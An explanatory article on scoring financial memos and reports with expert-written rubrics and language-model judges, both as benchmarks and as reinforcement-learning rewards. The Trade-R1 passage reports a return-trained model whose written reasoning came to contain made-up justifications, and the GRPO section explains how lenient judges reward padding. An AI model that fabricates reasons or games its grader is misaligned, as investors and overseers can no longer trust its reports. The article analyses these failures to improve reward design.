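# Expert-written rubrics and language-model judges as rewards for financial analysis

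## From an analyst's checklist to a training reward

Rubric-based grading scores a piece of work against a list of separate, weighted criteria. In finance, the work is typically an investment memo, a due-diligence report or a valuation. Analysts or bankers write the criteria, and a language model, called the judge, decides whether the work meets each one. Developers use the weighted total as a benchmark score to compare models, or as a reward that reinforcement learning trains a model (called the policy) to increase.

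*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "rubric" to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a teacher's unstated sense of quality into standards that another teacher can apply. It is less clear whether rubrics can do the same for financial judgment. That depends first on what the documents are for.

An investment memo goes to the people who decide whether to commit money, usually a committee at a fund or a bank. It describes the business, values it, sets out the risks and recommends what to do. A due-diligence report tends to come later, when a buyer or lender already wants the deal. Its writers check the seller's account of earnings, debts, contracts and disputes, and may well find a reason to pay less or walk away. An analyst's note is for investors in listed shares. It normally gives a buy, hold or sell recommendation and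 a target price, which the analyst expects the share to reach, usually within twelve months.

All three inform decisions about money, so one wrong figure can outweigh twenty good pages. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) built *BankerToolBench*, a benchmark of junior bankers' work, with 502 current and former investment bankers. They note that even small errors can jeopardise very large transactions.

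### Why there is no answer key

Norvane Packaging, an invented maker of food trays, has net debt (borrowings less cash) of €250 million and EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of €100 million. The one correct value for its net debt to EBITDA, a common measure of leverage, is therefore 2.5x.

Two analysts can value the same company differently without either making a mistake. Suppose both expect Norvane to produce free cash flow of €40 million next year, before payments to lenders, and expect this to grow by 2% a year indefinitely. They differ only on the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), the rate used to discount future cash flows, which one puts at 8% and the other at 9%. Dividing the cash flow by the WACC less the growth rate gives a company value of 40/0.06, or €667 million, for the first analyst and 40/0.07, or €571 million, for the second. After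 subtracting €250 million of debt, the shares are worth €417 million or €321 million. If the stock market values them at €370 million, the first analyst expects a gain of 13% and writes "buy", while the second expects a loss of 13% and writes "sell".

Lau and colleagues wrote prompts that leave the method, the choice of comparable companies and the assumptions to whoever does the work, because senior bankers give instructions that way. When they asked bankers to criticise the same finished deliverables, different bankers pointed to very different flaws. Grading against a single reference answer would mark down much of the competent work that departs from it.

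### Why the later share price is a poor reward

An obvious alternative is to base the reward on share prices, so that a "buy" memo earns a reward if the shares rise. *Trading-R1* (2025) describes such a reward, which compares a five-level recommendation, from strong sell to strong buy, with the share's later return net of the market and adds points for the report's structure.

Returns arrive late, but developers can avoid the wait by training on past dates. Noise is a larger problem, because the reward for one memo on one company is almost random. If sound analysis adds 3 percentage points a year and a typical share's return, net of the market, has a standard deviation of 30 points, it would take about 400 independent one-year recommendations for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero.

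Professional forecasts are roughly consistent with that arithmetic. *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?* (Bradshaw, Brown and Huang, 2013) examined twelve-month target prices from 2000 to 2009 and found an average absolute error of 45%, with implied returns exceeding actual returns by 15% on average. *Accuracy of European Stock Target Prices* (Almeida and Gaspar, 2020) found that consensus targets for 50 of the largest European stocks between 2004 and 2019 did not predict later prices. A reward based on prices would often have favored careless notes over careful ones.

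Training on such a reward can also damage the reasoning. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick Chinese shares, with the ten-day return above the index as its only reward. Over a four-month test, training raised the portfolio's return from 32.6% to 37.6%, but it also raised the hallucination rate in the model's written reasoning from 0.019 to 0.225. On US shares, which were not used in training, the return fell from 16.9% to 12.6%. The model had apparently learned which Chinese stocks had momentum and made up the justifications. The researchers then added a language-model judge that scored whether evidence, reasoning and decision agreed, and scaled the market reward by that score. In the better of their two versions, the hallucination rate on Chinese shares fell to 0.001, but the US return was 15.3%, still below the untrained model's.

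However, there is evidence that models can learn something from realised returns. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on S&P 500 stocks, first on filtered demonstrations and then on realised returns. A 30-billion-parameter model's score, which combines the direction and size of the forecast on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 27.4 to 54.7. But the researchers kept only tasks in which the evidence available at the time supported the move that followed, a selection that requires knowing the outcome. In the last test period, 130 of 412 candidate tasks qualified. On all 412, the larger model's score fell from 54.2 to 35.2, which was still the best of the six systems. The smaller trained model scored 25.9, below a simple momentum rule at 28.3.

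The time horizon also matters. *FinSMART* (2026) trained a model to read the sentiment of financial news using only same-day returns, because next-day returns matched the articles much less closely. Returns are therefore unlikely to be a useful training signal for a memo about the next three years. Many documents also have no later price to judge them against, because the company is private or the committee turned the deal down and nobody will learn how it would have gone.

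### The rubric score

A rubric breaks the document into statements that a reader can check one at a time. For criterion *i*, let *wᵢ* be its weight and let *pᵢ* be 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not. The rubric score is

S = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

or the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Lau and colleagues use this formula, multiplied by 100, with weights of 10 for a critical criterion, 5 for a major one, 3 for a minor one and 1 for something nice to have. Their rubrics average 150 criteria per task. Eight are enough for a memo on Norvane.

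Two memos answer the request. Memo A is short and gets the figures right. It calculates that if Norvane lost its largest customer and EBITDA fell by €35 million as a result, leverage would rise from 2.5x to about 3.8x. It leaves out the other three risks. Memo B names every risk but doesn't estimate the effect of any of them, and it wrongly gives leverage as 2.0x.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
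|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow correct | 10 | met | met |
| Net debt to EBITDA correct at 2.5x | 10 | met | unmet |
| Recommendation with target price | 5 | met | met |
| Customer concentration identified and its earnings effect estimated | 5 | met | unmet |
| Refinancing risk identified | 3 | unmet | met |
| Input-cost risk identified | 3 | unmet | met |
| Regulatory risk identified | 3 | unmet | met |
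| Sources disclosed | 1 | met | met |
| Rubric score | 40 | 31/40 = 0.775 | 25/40 = 0.625 |

Memo A is incomplete, since a lender would also want to know when the debt falls due, but a committee could still act on it. A committee that relied on memo B would think the company safer than it is.

This result depends on the weights. Memo A meets five of the eight criteria and memo B meets six, so if every criterion counted the same, memo B would win even if the judge made no errors.

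Some rubrics also contain negative criteria, which subtract points for faults. Suppose the Norvane rubric had a ninth criterion, "attributes to the company a figure that its accounts do not contain", with a weight of −5. If the denominator included that weight, a flawless memo would score 40/35, or 1.14. Summing only the positive weights in the denominator keeps the maximum at 1, and one invented figure would lower memo B's score from 25/40 to 20/40. The other solution is to reword the criterion as "contains no invented figures" and give it a positive weight. This keeps the formula simple, but a blank page would earn those points.

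A judge can also read the whole rubric and return one overall score, such as 7 out of 10. The designer then doesn't have to tune weights, and the score can reflect how the parts of a memo fit together. But a single score doesn't show whether the judge took the leverage figure into account. With separate verdicts, a banker can check the record and find which rubric item the judge got wrong.

### Rubrics as Rewards

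The usual method for turning rubric grades into a training signal comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, July 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI. Others had already used checklists, mostly to evaluate models or to pick the better of two answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* used the rubric score directly as the reinforcement learning reward for each answer the policy produced.

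The researchers used about 20,000 prompts in medicine and about 20,000 in science, but none in finance. Language models wrote most of the rubrics from a reference answer, averaging 7.5 criteria per question, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In the version where the judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion, these labels became weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Pitfalls could carry a positive weight because the researchers worded them so that an answer met the criterion by avoiding the fault. For each prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model being trained wrote 16 answers. A small commercial model, GPT-4o mini, judged them, and the training algorithm then updated the model.

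The method beat training on a 1-to-10 score from a judge without a rubric, by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may reflect that model's grading tendencies. The smaller gain is more reassuring because a multiple-choice test has an answer key.

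Some of the smaller comparisons are relevant to finance. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, rubrics written by physicians led to a score of 34.8%. Rubrics written by a model led to 35.9% when the model had a reference answer and 32.0% when it didn't. Expert knowledge evidently helped, though it could come from a good reference answer as well as from the criteria. Scoring the answer as a whole against the rubric worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts on each criterion.

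The weights made little difference in a further test, where the score was 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% with them. That result is not a safe guide to the Norvane memo, where equal weights reverse the ranking. Scores on most criteria for a medical answer may well rise and fall together, so that any weighting gives a similar ranking, but a memo can easily list many risks and still get leverage wrong.

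### From the score to the update

Gunjal and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to DeepSeekMath, a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO ignores the absolute level of a score. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the judge scores them all, and each answer *i* with reward *Rᵢ* receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

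Training then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the version of the formula in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025), every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If memo B has a positive advantage, training makes its sentence with the wrong leverage more likely, along with its correct cash flow.

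In a group of only memos A and B, correct verdicts give a mean of 0.70, and each memo lies 0.075 from it. The standard deviation is also 0.075, so the advantages are +1 for A and −1 for B. Suppose the judge then makes two mistakes, one after the other. It first credits memo B for merely naming customer concentration, although the criterion asks for an estimate. It then also accepts 2.0x as the leverage.

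| Verdicts on memo B | Score of A | Score of B | A's distance from the mean | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.775 | 0.625 | +0.075 | +1 | −1 |
| Naming customer concentration is enough | 0.775 | 0.750 | +0.0125 | +1 | −1 |
| Leverage of 2.0x also accepted | 0.775 | 1.000 | −0.1125 | −1 | +1 |

After the second mistake the advantages change sign, and training moves the policy toward memos like B. The first mistake removes five sixths of A's lead but doesn't change the last two columns. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies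 that division as the step that changes the objective. Under Dr. GRPO the fourth column is the advantage, so the first mistake shrinks the push toward memo A to a sixth of its size.

Groups are usually larger, and in them the smaller mistake also does harm. If the group also includes a memo C at 0.50 and a memo D at 0.90, correct verdicts give memo B an advantage of −0.50, so training discourages it. If the judge credits the bare mention of customer concentration, B's score rises to 0.75 and the group mean to 0.731, which makes B's advantage +0.13. One generous verdict on a five-point criterion thus leads training to encourage, if only slightly, a memo it should discourage. Repeated over thousands of prompts, the same leniency would teach the policy that naming a risk earns as much reward as estimating it, which encourages padding, and that the figures are not checked.

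### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

How often a judge makes such mistakes is a matter of comparing its verdicts with those of practitioners. Raw agreement flatters the judge, because two raters who both mark most criteria as met will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose a banker and a judge each mark 66% of criteria as met and agree on 85% of them. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "met" in 0.66 × 0.66, or 43.6%, of cases and "unmet" in 0.34 × 0.34, or 11.6%. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.55, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or about 0.67. If both had marked 90% of criteria as met, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.17.

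Unlike the reward, however, kappa gives every criterion the same weight. The two Norvane memos receive 16 verdicts, eight each. A judge that makes both mistakes on memo B and no others agrees with the banker on 14 verdicts (87.5%). The banker marks 11 criteria as met and the judge marks 13, so chance agreement is 0.62 and kappa is again 0.67. Despite that level of agreement, the judge ranks the two memos in the wrong order.

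## How finance professionals write the criteria

A judge can match bankers' verdicts every time and still reward poor work, because it only applies the criteria it receives. If Norvane's largest customer could cancel its contract at a month's notice and no criterion mentioned this, a memo that left it out would lose no points.

### BankerToolBench's procedure

Lau and colleagues had 172 bankers build the 100 tasks in BankerToolBench, which took more than 5,700 hours. Each banker first passed an assessment, which included drafting criteria and finding faults in existing ones, and then had a day of training in writing rubrics. A task went through four steps:

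1. The author writes a request that closely follows one they once received at their bank, then does the work. This took five hours on average and up to 21. The author also explains each step and the main judgment calls.
2. The researchers run an AI agent on the same request and files. The author compares its output with their own and drafts the rubric.
3. A second banker, who has experience in writing rubrics, comments on the whole task or edits it, and the author revises. They repeat this until both are satisfied.
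4. Two more bankers accept or reject the task. A single rejection sends it back to step 3.

Many drafts were rejected. Before each human review, a language model flagged problems in the draft, such as criteria that overlapped or combined several demands.

The AI attempt in step 2 helps the rubric writer notice requirements that bankers take for granted. A banker might never think to require working formulas in a forecast, because no colleague would hand in a spreadsheet of typed-in numbers. AI agents do, and a published criterion with the maximum weight forbids such spreadsheets. But the rubric then partly reflects how one agent failed at the time, and a model trained on it may learn to fail in ways the writer never saw.

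Whoever writes a rubric also gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 10. Bankers rechecked every critical criterion (weight 10) to confirm that work failing it would be unacceptable to a client. Yet in a rubric of 150 criteria with a mean weight of 4, work that failed one critical criterion would lose only 10 of 600 points, or 1.7%. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that even work scoring above 95 can be unfit to send.

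Each criterion belongs to one of six categories:

- technical correctness
- client readiness and presentation
- instruction following
- transparency and auditability, which covers the disclosure of sources and assumptions
- internal consistency, meaning that names and figures match across files
- risk and compliance

According to the paper, every rubric has several criteria in each category, but the 13 tasks that the researchers used to test their judge average fewer than one criterion each on risk and compliance. Of the 1,356 criteria in those tasks, 466 concern presentation, 354 concern technical correctness and only 11 concern risk and compliance. These counts ignore the weights, and technical correctness had the largest target weight. Still, this mix suits a spreadsheet better than an investment memo, where the risks are a large part of what the committee needs to know.

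### How much of the rubric the bankers wrote

Early in the project, committees of bankers wrote their own rubrics and graded one another's work and AI output however they liked. They struggled to agree quickly, and their rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly. Lau and colleagues then gave them draft criteria, written by a language model, that they could adapt to the task. They also set targets for the number and weight of criteria in each category, based on what senior bankers thought mattered most. Finally, they provided templates for each type of task, in which the bankers only had to fill in key values. A template for a leveraged buyout (a purchase financed largely with debt) would have blanks for figures such as EBITDA and debt.

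Giving experts a long list of plausible criteria weakens the claim that they wrote the rubrics, because they will probably spend more time correcting the list than asking what is missing. It is more accurate to say that they completed and checked the rubrics. That is still a substantial contribution, since the expected figures come from people who did the task themselves. But the consistency between rubrics comes largely from the templates and targets, so it is poor evidence that bankers agree on what good work looks like.

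Most of the bankers who contributed were junior. Analysts (the most junior grade) made up 47% and associates (the next grade) 38%, while directors and vice presidents were 12% and managing directors 1%. Contributors had an average of 3.4 years of investment banking experience, with a median of 2.8 and a minimum of two. The researchers also interviewed eight "senior bankers" when deciding which tasks to include, but the paper lists three of them as analysts, four as associates and one as a managing director.

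For a benchmark of junior bankers' work, this is a reasonable choice. Analysts and associates build the models, so they know which errors are easy to miss and what a vice president will send back. They have less experience deciding whether to do the deal. An analyst would notice that memo B gives Norvane's leverage as 2.0x, but someone who has sat on a credit committee might care more about whether the largest customer is likely to leave. Some of the criteria reflect a junior banker's priorities. One requires a slide deck to use a standard blue palette that matches the bank's formatting, and the judge failed a deck that used Netflix red. Only one of the 100 tasks asks for a Word document, the format BankerToolBench associates with written memos. Its rubrics are therefore better evidence about models and presentations than about investment recommendations.

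Some evidence suggests that the rubrics capture what bankers value. Lau and colleagues collected 172 ratings of AI-generated work from 21 bankers, who did not use the rubrics. Work with a rubric score of at least 80 was 3.35 times as likely as lower-scoring work to be judged as needing light edits or none. A favourable rating from one banker predicted a second banker's rating only slightly better, with a ratio of 3.68.

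In a separate blind comparison of two strong models' work, bankers preferred the output with the higher rubric score 76% of the time, excluding ties. When the researchers asked the bankers about their choices, many admitted they had forgotten to check things like whether the key spreadsheet values were formulas. A long checklist has an advantage here over a quick expert opinion.

### Experts draft and a model edits

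*ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of financial research led by the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, with more than 50 experts from over 40 organisations. For each of its 40 report-writing tasks, financial experts drafted a rubric and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, refined it. At least three other experts then reviewed the result, and the organisers settled the final version. Because the experts write first, their own priorities are more likely to shape the rubric than if the model drafted it. The model could still remove an unusual but important criterion, and the reviewers would have to notice the omission.

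These rubrics are also much shorter. They divide 100 points among four to six broad dimensions and 12 to 16 narrower ones, so a typical item is worth about seven points. For each item, the judge assigns a number of points instead of marking a single fact as met or unmet. This lets the expert include qualities that a yes-or-no check can't capture, but it leaves more of the assessment to the judge.

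The experts' experience is hard to compare with the bankers'. Li and colleagues report that most participants had at least ten years of "combined academic and professional experience", which may include time at university. Elsewhere they say that most of the people who developed the report tasks had more than three years in their field.

### Criteria drawn from finished work

Professionals often can't explain everything they look for in a document, but the documents they write may show it. In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,723 public documents by Chinese finance professionals in 57 occupations, with at least 20 per occupation. A language model identified features of each document's structure, analysis and conventions, kept those that appeared in at least 60% of an occupation's documents, and turned them into weighted criteria. The finished rubrics have 38 to 49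 criteria per task.

The 60% rule filters out personal habits, but it also favours convention. Almost every broker's report has a risk disclosure section, partly because compliance departments want one, so a criterion for that section will survive. An unusually good piece of analysis may appear in one report out of twenty, and the rule would discard a criterion for it.

Using real documents to write rubrics may add little for reports like the ones in this field. Wang and colleagues measured how many professional standards from a separate set of documents each rubric covered. In familiar genres, which they took to include research reports, a model that saw only the task description covered 89.2% of the standards, compared with 90.7% for the method based on real documents. The gap was far larger for specialised work such as regulatory filings, at 78.0% against 99.1%.

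Each task also comes with a real professional's document, which can be used to test the rubric. Wang and colleagues point out that a win for the professional's document would be "close to tautological" if the criteria came from that same document. For their main comparison, they used criteria drawn from other documents of the same type, with four language models as judges.

| Author of the document | Tasks with the highest score | Mean score | 95% interval |
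|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 8 of 20 | 73.7 | 68.5 to 78.9 |
| Claude Code | 7 of 20 | 69.6 | 62.7 to 76.6 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 70.3 | 64.4 to 76.2 |
| Qoder | 2 of 20 | 70.2 | 65.6 to 74.7 |

The three AI agents each scored about 70, and all the intervals overlap. The human document came first on only eight of the 20 tasks, even with exact ties counted in its favour. It led on data accuracy, compliance, structure and presentation, while Qoder led on analytical depth and risk disclosure.

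The agents may have been almost as good as the professionals, or the rubric may mostly reward the usual features of the genre, which a model can reproduce after reading thousands of examples. No practitioner graded the documents, so the scores can't show which explanation is right. With 20 tasks, the overlap also doesn't prove that the documents were equally good. But the result gives little reason to trust the rubric to distinguish professional judgment from a competent imitation. A more direct test would be to plant a wrong leverage figure in the human document and see how far its score falls.

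### Criteria written by models under expert guidance

Writing a new rubric for every question is expensive, and the expected figures go out of date with each company filing. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts write general guidance once and left individual criteria to language models. The guidance covers which sources to accept, how to check calculations and how to divide the points. Models also drafted a bank of criteria for 200 recurring types of task, and experts screened it for faults and duplicates. For each new question, one model researches the expected values and writes the criteria, and a model from a different company reopens the sources and recalculates the figures. Software enforces rules such as giving more than half of the points to what the question asks for.

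Lee and colleagues then compared these generated rubrics with expert ones in a blind review. Three in-house analysts saw the same 45 questions, 15 from each of three benchmarks: BigFinanceBench, Finance Agent Benchmark and FrontierFinance, by Zhang and colleagues at Samaya AI. For each question, they chose which of two unlabelled rubrics they would rather grade with. Of the 135 judgments, 107 favoured the generated rubric, 21 favoured the expert one and seven were ties. Each analyst preferred the generated rubrics by a wide margin.

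The analysts agreed much less on which questions were the exceptions. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.03. It was low partly because the generated rubric won so often that chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, which is also why Cohen's kappa falls when both raters mark 90% of criteria as met. But the analysts also wanted different things. One objected to rubrics that award points for every step, because a useless answer that stopped halfway could still earn half the marks. Another preferred credit for each step, so that a grader could see where a calculation went wrong and one mistake wouldn't cancel the credit for the other steps.

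Several expert rubrics lost because they required facts that the question didn't ask for. The generated rubrics also had faults. One put half of its points on a new chief executive's name and start date, although most of the question was about how the share price had reacted. Another gave 12.4 points out of 100 just for looking up the starting revenues, which would have earned nothing under the expert rubric.

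The size of the preference may not be reliable. The analysts were in-house, and the bank of tasks grew out of in-house analysts' questions, so the generated rubrics may match the house style. The blinding was also imperfect, because generated rubrics used fractions of a point and expert ones used whole numbers. Analysts could see this difference, though they couldn't tell which format came from an expert. Still, the comparison shows that practitioners don't necessarily prefer rubrics written by other practitioners.

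### Errors in expert rubrics

Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained factual or accounting errors. Lee and colleagues confirmed the first two against the companies' annual reports before the review, and the third was found during the review.

- For Shake Shack, the rubric let changes in pre-opening and administrative expenses affect restaurant-level profit, a measure that excludes both.
- For Intel, it stated that revenue had fallen in 2024 in two divisions where it had grown.
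- For Tesla, the figure for car sales in the fourth quarter of 2024 didn't fit with the other revenue figures in the same rubric. One analyst identified it as the third-quarter number.

That is 7% of the rubrics, and probably a minimum, since the review didn't check every value. The two analysts who used an AI assistant with web access to check figures spotted all three errors. The third, without one, never commented on the wrong values in the Shake Shack and Intel rubrics and preferred the expert version for Shake Shack. Experienced reviewers can evidently miss a wrong number when they are thinking about coverage and weights, so adding reviewers may help less than requiring someone to check the numbers against the filing.

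In a benchmark, an error like the Intel one takes a few points from every correct answer. In training it does more damage. Each time the question comes up, the judge gives points to answers that report a decline and withholds them from answers that correctly report growth, so GRPO makes the incorrect answers more likely. A more accurate judge would not fix this, because it would apply the wrong criterion more reliably.

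### How wording decides what the score measures

Even a criterion with no errors can measure something other than what its author intended. Suppose the Norvane rubric contains "mentions refinancing risk". The sentence "Norvane faces refinancing risk if credit conditions tighten" meets it, but would be equally true of most companies with debt. If the criterion is instead "states when the debt matures and whether cash flow covers it", the writer has to find out that, say, €150 million of borrowings falls due in two years, and compare this with free cash flow of about €80 million over the same period, before interest. The committee then learns from the memo that Norvane will need to refinance at least €70 million.

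| First wording | Rewritten criterion | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions refinancing risk | States when the debt matures and whether cash flow covers it | A stock warning no longer earns the points |
| Discusses leverage | States net debt to EBITDA as 2.5x | Memo B, which gives 2.0x, no longer passes |
| Values the company at €667 million | The company value follows from the memo's stated WACC and growth rate | The analyst who uses a WACC of 9% and gets €571 million also passes |

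The refinancing criterion still has a weakness because it combines two requirements. If a memo gives the maturity date but doesn't address cash flow, it gets no credit, or full credit from a lenient judge. BankerToolBench's reviewers would normally ask the author to split the criterion in two. That makes each verdict clearer but also lets a memo earn points for the date alone, so the author should give most of the weight to the comparison with cash flow.

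Wang and colleagues reject criteria such as "the analysis is deep and thorough" because graders could easily disagree about them. One criterion they recommend instead awards up to four points for listing a fund's volatility, drawdown (its fall from a peak), Sharpe ratio (its return relative to risk) and beta (its sensitivity to the market). Any grader can check whether the figures are listed, but a fund report could get all four wrong and still earn full marks. Another of their examples requires the parts of a fund's outperformance to add up to the total within 0.3 percentage points, which is just as easy to check and much harder to satisfy with invented numbers.

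Lee and colleagues' results suggest how much the expected value matters. They tested several automatic methods of writing rubrics on BigFinanceBench and measured the share of expert criteria each one reproduced. Qworld, a general-purpose method, reproduced 91.8% of the criteria when a match required only the same demand, but 24.1% when it also required the same expected value. Its ranking of eight models' answers had a correlation of 0.42 with the ranking under the expert rubrics, the lowest of the six methods. FinAutoRubric reproduced fewer of the demands, at 77.7%, but 60.8% with their expected values, and its correlation was 0.62. The two methods differ in other ways, so the values may not explain the whole gap. But it makes sense that a judge using a rubric without them would struggle to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

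A criterion can also require a more precise value than the task's information supports. In one BankerToolBench task, a valuation of the ride-hailing company Uber, a critical criterion requires a total enterprise value of $84,508.5 million, give or take 5%. The request specifies a WACC of 12% and the multiple of EBITDA used to value the company at the end of the forecast, but it gives no growth rate. In the banker's own solution, revenue grows by 7% a year and costs by 6%. Raising revenue growth to 8% with the same costs would increase the value by nearly half, so a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point would change it by the full 5%. Unless the files that came with the task supply the growth rate, this criterion mostly tests whether the answer's growth assumptions match the banker's.

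The third rewrite in the table avoids this by checking the value against the memo's own assumptions. Similarly, when the evidence supports more than one convention, FinAutoRubric stores an accepted value for each and passes an answer that follows one of them consistently. But a memo that reached "buy" by discounting Norvane's cash flows at 4% could pass a consistency check, so the rubric also needs a criterion for whether the discount rate is reasonable.

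## The main expert-rubric benchmarks and how models score on them

Four benchmarks grade finance work against rubrics written by finance professionals. Each tests different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 finance and 500 law questions of the kind people ask a chat assistant. About a quarter of the finance questions are written from a non-expert's standpoint. A model can answer them without looking anything up. Criteria have weights from −10 to +10, so a response loses points for bad advice.

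*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) contains research questions that each have one short answer. One question is how much Spotify's executives would receive if a buyer paid $800 a share, and the answer is $23.7 billion. An AI agent has to find the filings, choose the right definitions and do the calculation. The judges see the record of its work as well as its answer.

*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) covers more of an investor's work. Its questions range from how many people US Steel employs to a screen of large biotech companies with 300 criteria. The benchmark belongs to the company Samaya AI, and an unrelated finance benchmark has the same name.

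BankerToolBench asks for the most finished work: spreadsheets, slide decks and reports that took bankers five hours on average.

| Benchmark | Task | Source of the criteria | Tasks | Criteria | Judge | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench, finance part | Advice in a chat | Finance professionals working for Scale AI | 600 | 10,264 | o4-mini | 53.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 (a model from February 2026) |
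| BigFinanceBench | Research question with one answer | 52 practitioners, mostly bankers and private equity investors | 928 | 15,656 | Average of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (June 2026) |
| BankerToolBench | Spreadsheets, decks and reports | 172 bankers, starting from a model's drafts | 100 | About 15,000 | Agentic judge using Gemini 3 Flash | 58.1%, GPT-5.4 (April 2026) |
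| FrontierFinance (Samaya AI) | Investment research | Samaya's finance experts | 220 | 11,543 | Majority of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.0%, Samaya's own system; 49.2%, Claude Fable 5 (August 2026) |

All of these scores predate the models released in September 2026. The PRBench figure comes from the leaderboard of Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5, one of the top models in the original paper. On BigFinanceBench, no model in the paper got more than 45% of final answers right, but Rogo, the financial AI company that created the benchmark, has since reported 53% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

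Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a separate test of core analyst tasks, gives a more current ranking. In its October 2026 results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.6%, the same as the older Claude Opus 5.

Three broader benchmarks include some finance, so their overall scores mix it with other work. ProfBench grades scientific and business reports, GDPval covers 44 occupations, including financial and investment analysts, and APEX-Agents covers investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Lau and colleagues compared BankerToolBench with the finance tasks in GDPval and APEX-Agents. Investment banking tasks in APEX-Agents take a person 1.4 hours on average and typically have fewer than three criteria, and only 17% require a file as output. GDPval's tasks take about seven hours, but the researchers think these tasks leave out gathering information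 and making judgment calls.

Bankers who looked at both benchmarks complained that incomplete rubrics could give unusable work a high score. Lau and colleagues had a rival benchmark to promote, but the complaint makes sense. Under a rubric with two criteria, a memo on Norvane could earn full marks just by stating the leverage correctly and recommending "buy".

### What the percentages depend on

Some of these benchmarks deliberately select tasks that models do badly on. A question entered BigFinanceBench only if Rogo's own agent and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini had answered it incorrectly. PRBench has a "Hard" subset of the 300 finance tasks on which the tested models did worst on average. The best score on that subset was 39%, against 51% on the full set. Low scores therefore partly reflect the selection, and they don't measure what share of bank analysts' ordinary work a model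 could do.

The weights differ too. Samaya's headline score counts every criterion equally, and 74% of the criteria check for a fact, so memo B would score higher than memo A. Zhang and colleagues also report a score for "must-have" criteria alone, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.99 across systems. This shows only that systems with more of the essential facts also had more of the others, and an individual answer can still score well overall while missing the most important fact.

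Tools can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.5 scored 20.7% on Samaya's benchmark with only its built-in web search, and 43.5% with an open-source set of six finance tools that included access to company filings and market prices. With the same change, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 33.0% to 45.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 31%. On BankerToolBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 in three agent frameworks that all had the same data sources. This suggests that access to information made more difference than the software around the model.

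Partial credit also raises the totals. On BigFinanceBench, rubric scores were 16 percentage points higher on average than the share of correct final answers. Models ranked in mostly the same order on both measures, but Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 8.7 points on final answers and lost to it by 2.3 on the rubric. Rogo attributes this to Pro often giving a confident answer without completing the process. Pro may also have done some steps without showing them, and the judges can only credit work they can see. Training on rubric scores would therefore favor Flash's habits over Pro's, and training on final answers would do the reverse.

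### How 58% can mean no finished work

On BankerToolBench, GPT-5.4 earned 58.1% of the weighted points. Lau and colleagues also applied stricter tests:

| Test | GPT-5.4's result |
|---|---|
| Scores above 80 | 16% of tasks |
| Scores above 80 in all three attempts | 13% of tasks |
| Meets every critical criterion | 2% of tasks |
| Bankers would send it as it stands | 0% of rated outputs |

The threshold of 80 comes from the bankers' 172 ratings of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The bankers answered how close each output was to something they would send to their vice president or managing director, on a scale from 1 (unusable) to 5 (sendable as it is). None of the outputs received a 5. The researchers therefore counted a 4, which meant that the work needed light edits, as acceptable. For each possible threshold T, they then calculated a ratio called the relative risk:

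Relative risk = share acceptable among work scoring T or more / share acceptable among work scoring below T

They chose the threshold with the highest ratio, which is how they arrived at 80 and its ratio of 3.35.

The ratio of 3.35 doesn't show how much of the higher-scoring work bankers accepted. If they accepted 10% of the work below 80, they accepted 33.5% of the work above it, and two thirds of the outputs that "passed" would still need substantial changes. If they accepted 25% of the lower-scoring work, they accepted 84% of the higher-scoring work. The 16% pass rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a banker would accept GPT-5.4's work.

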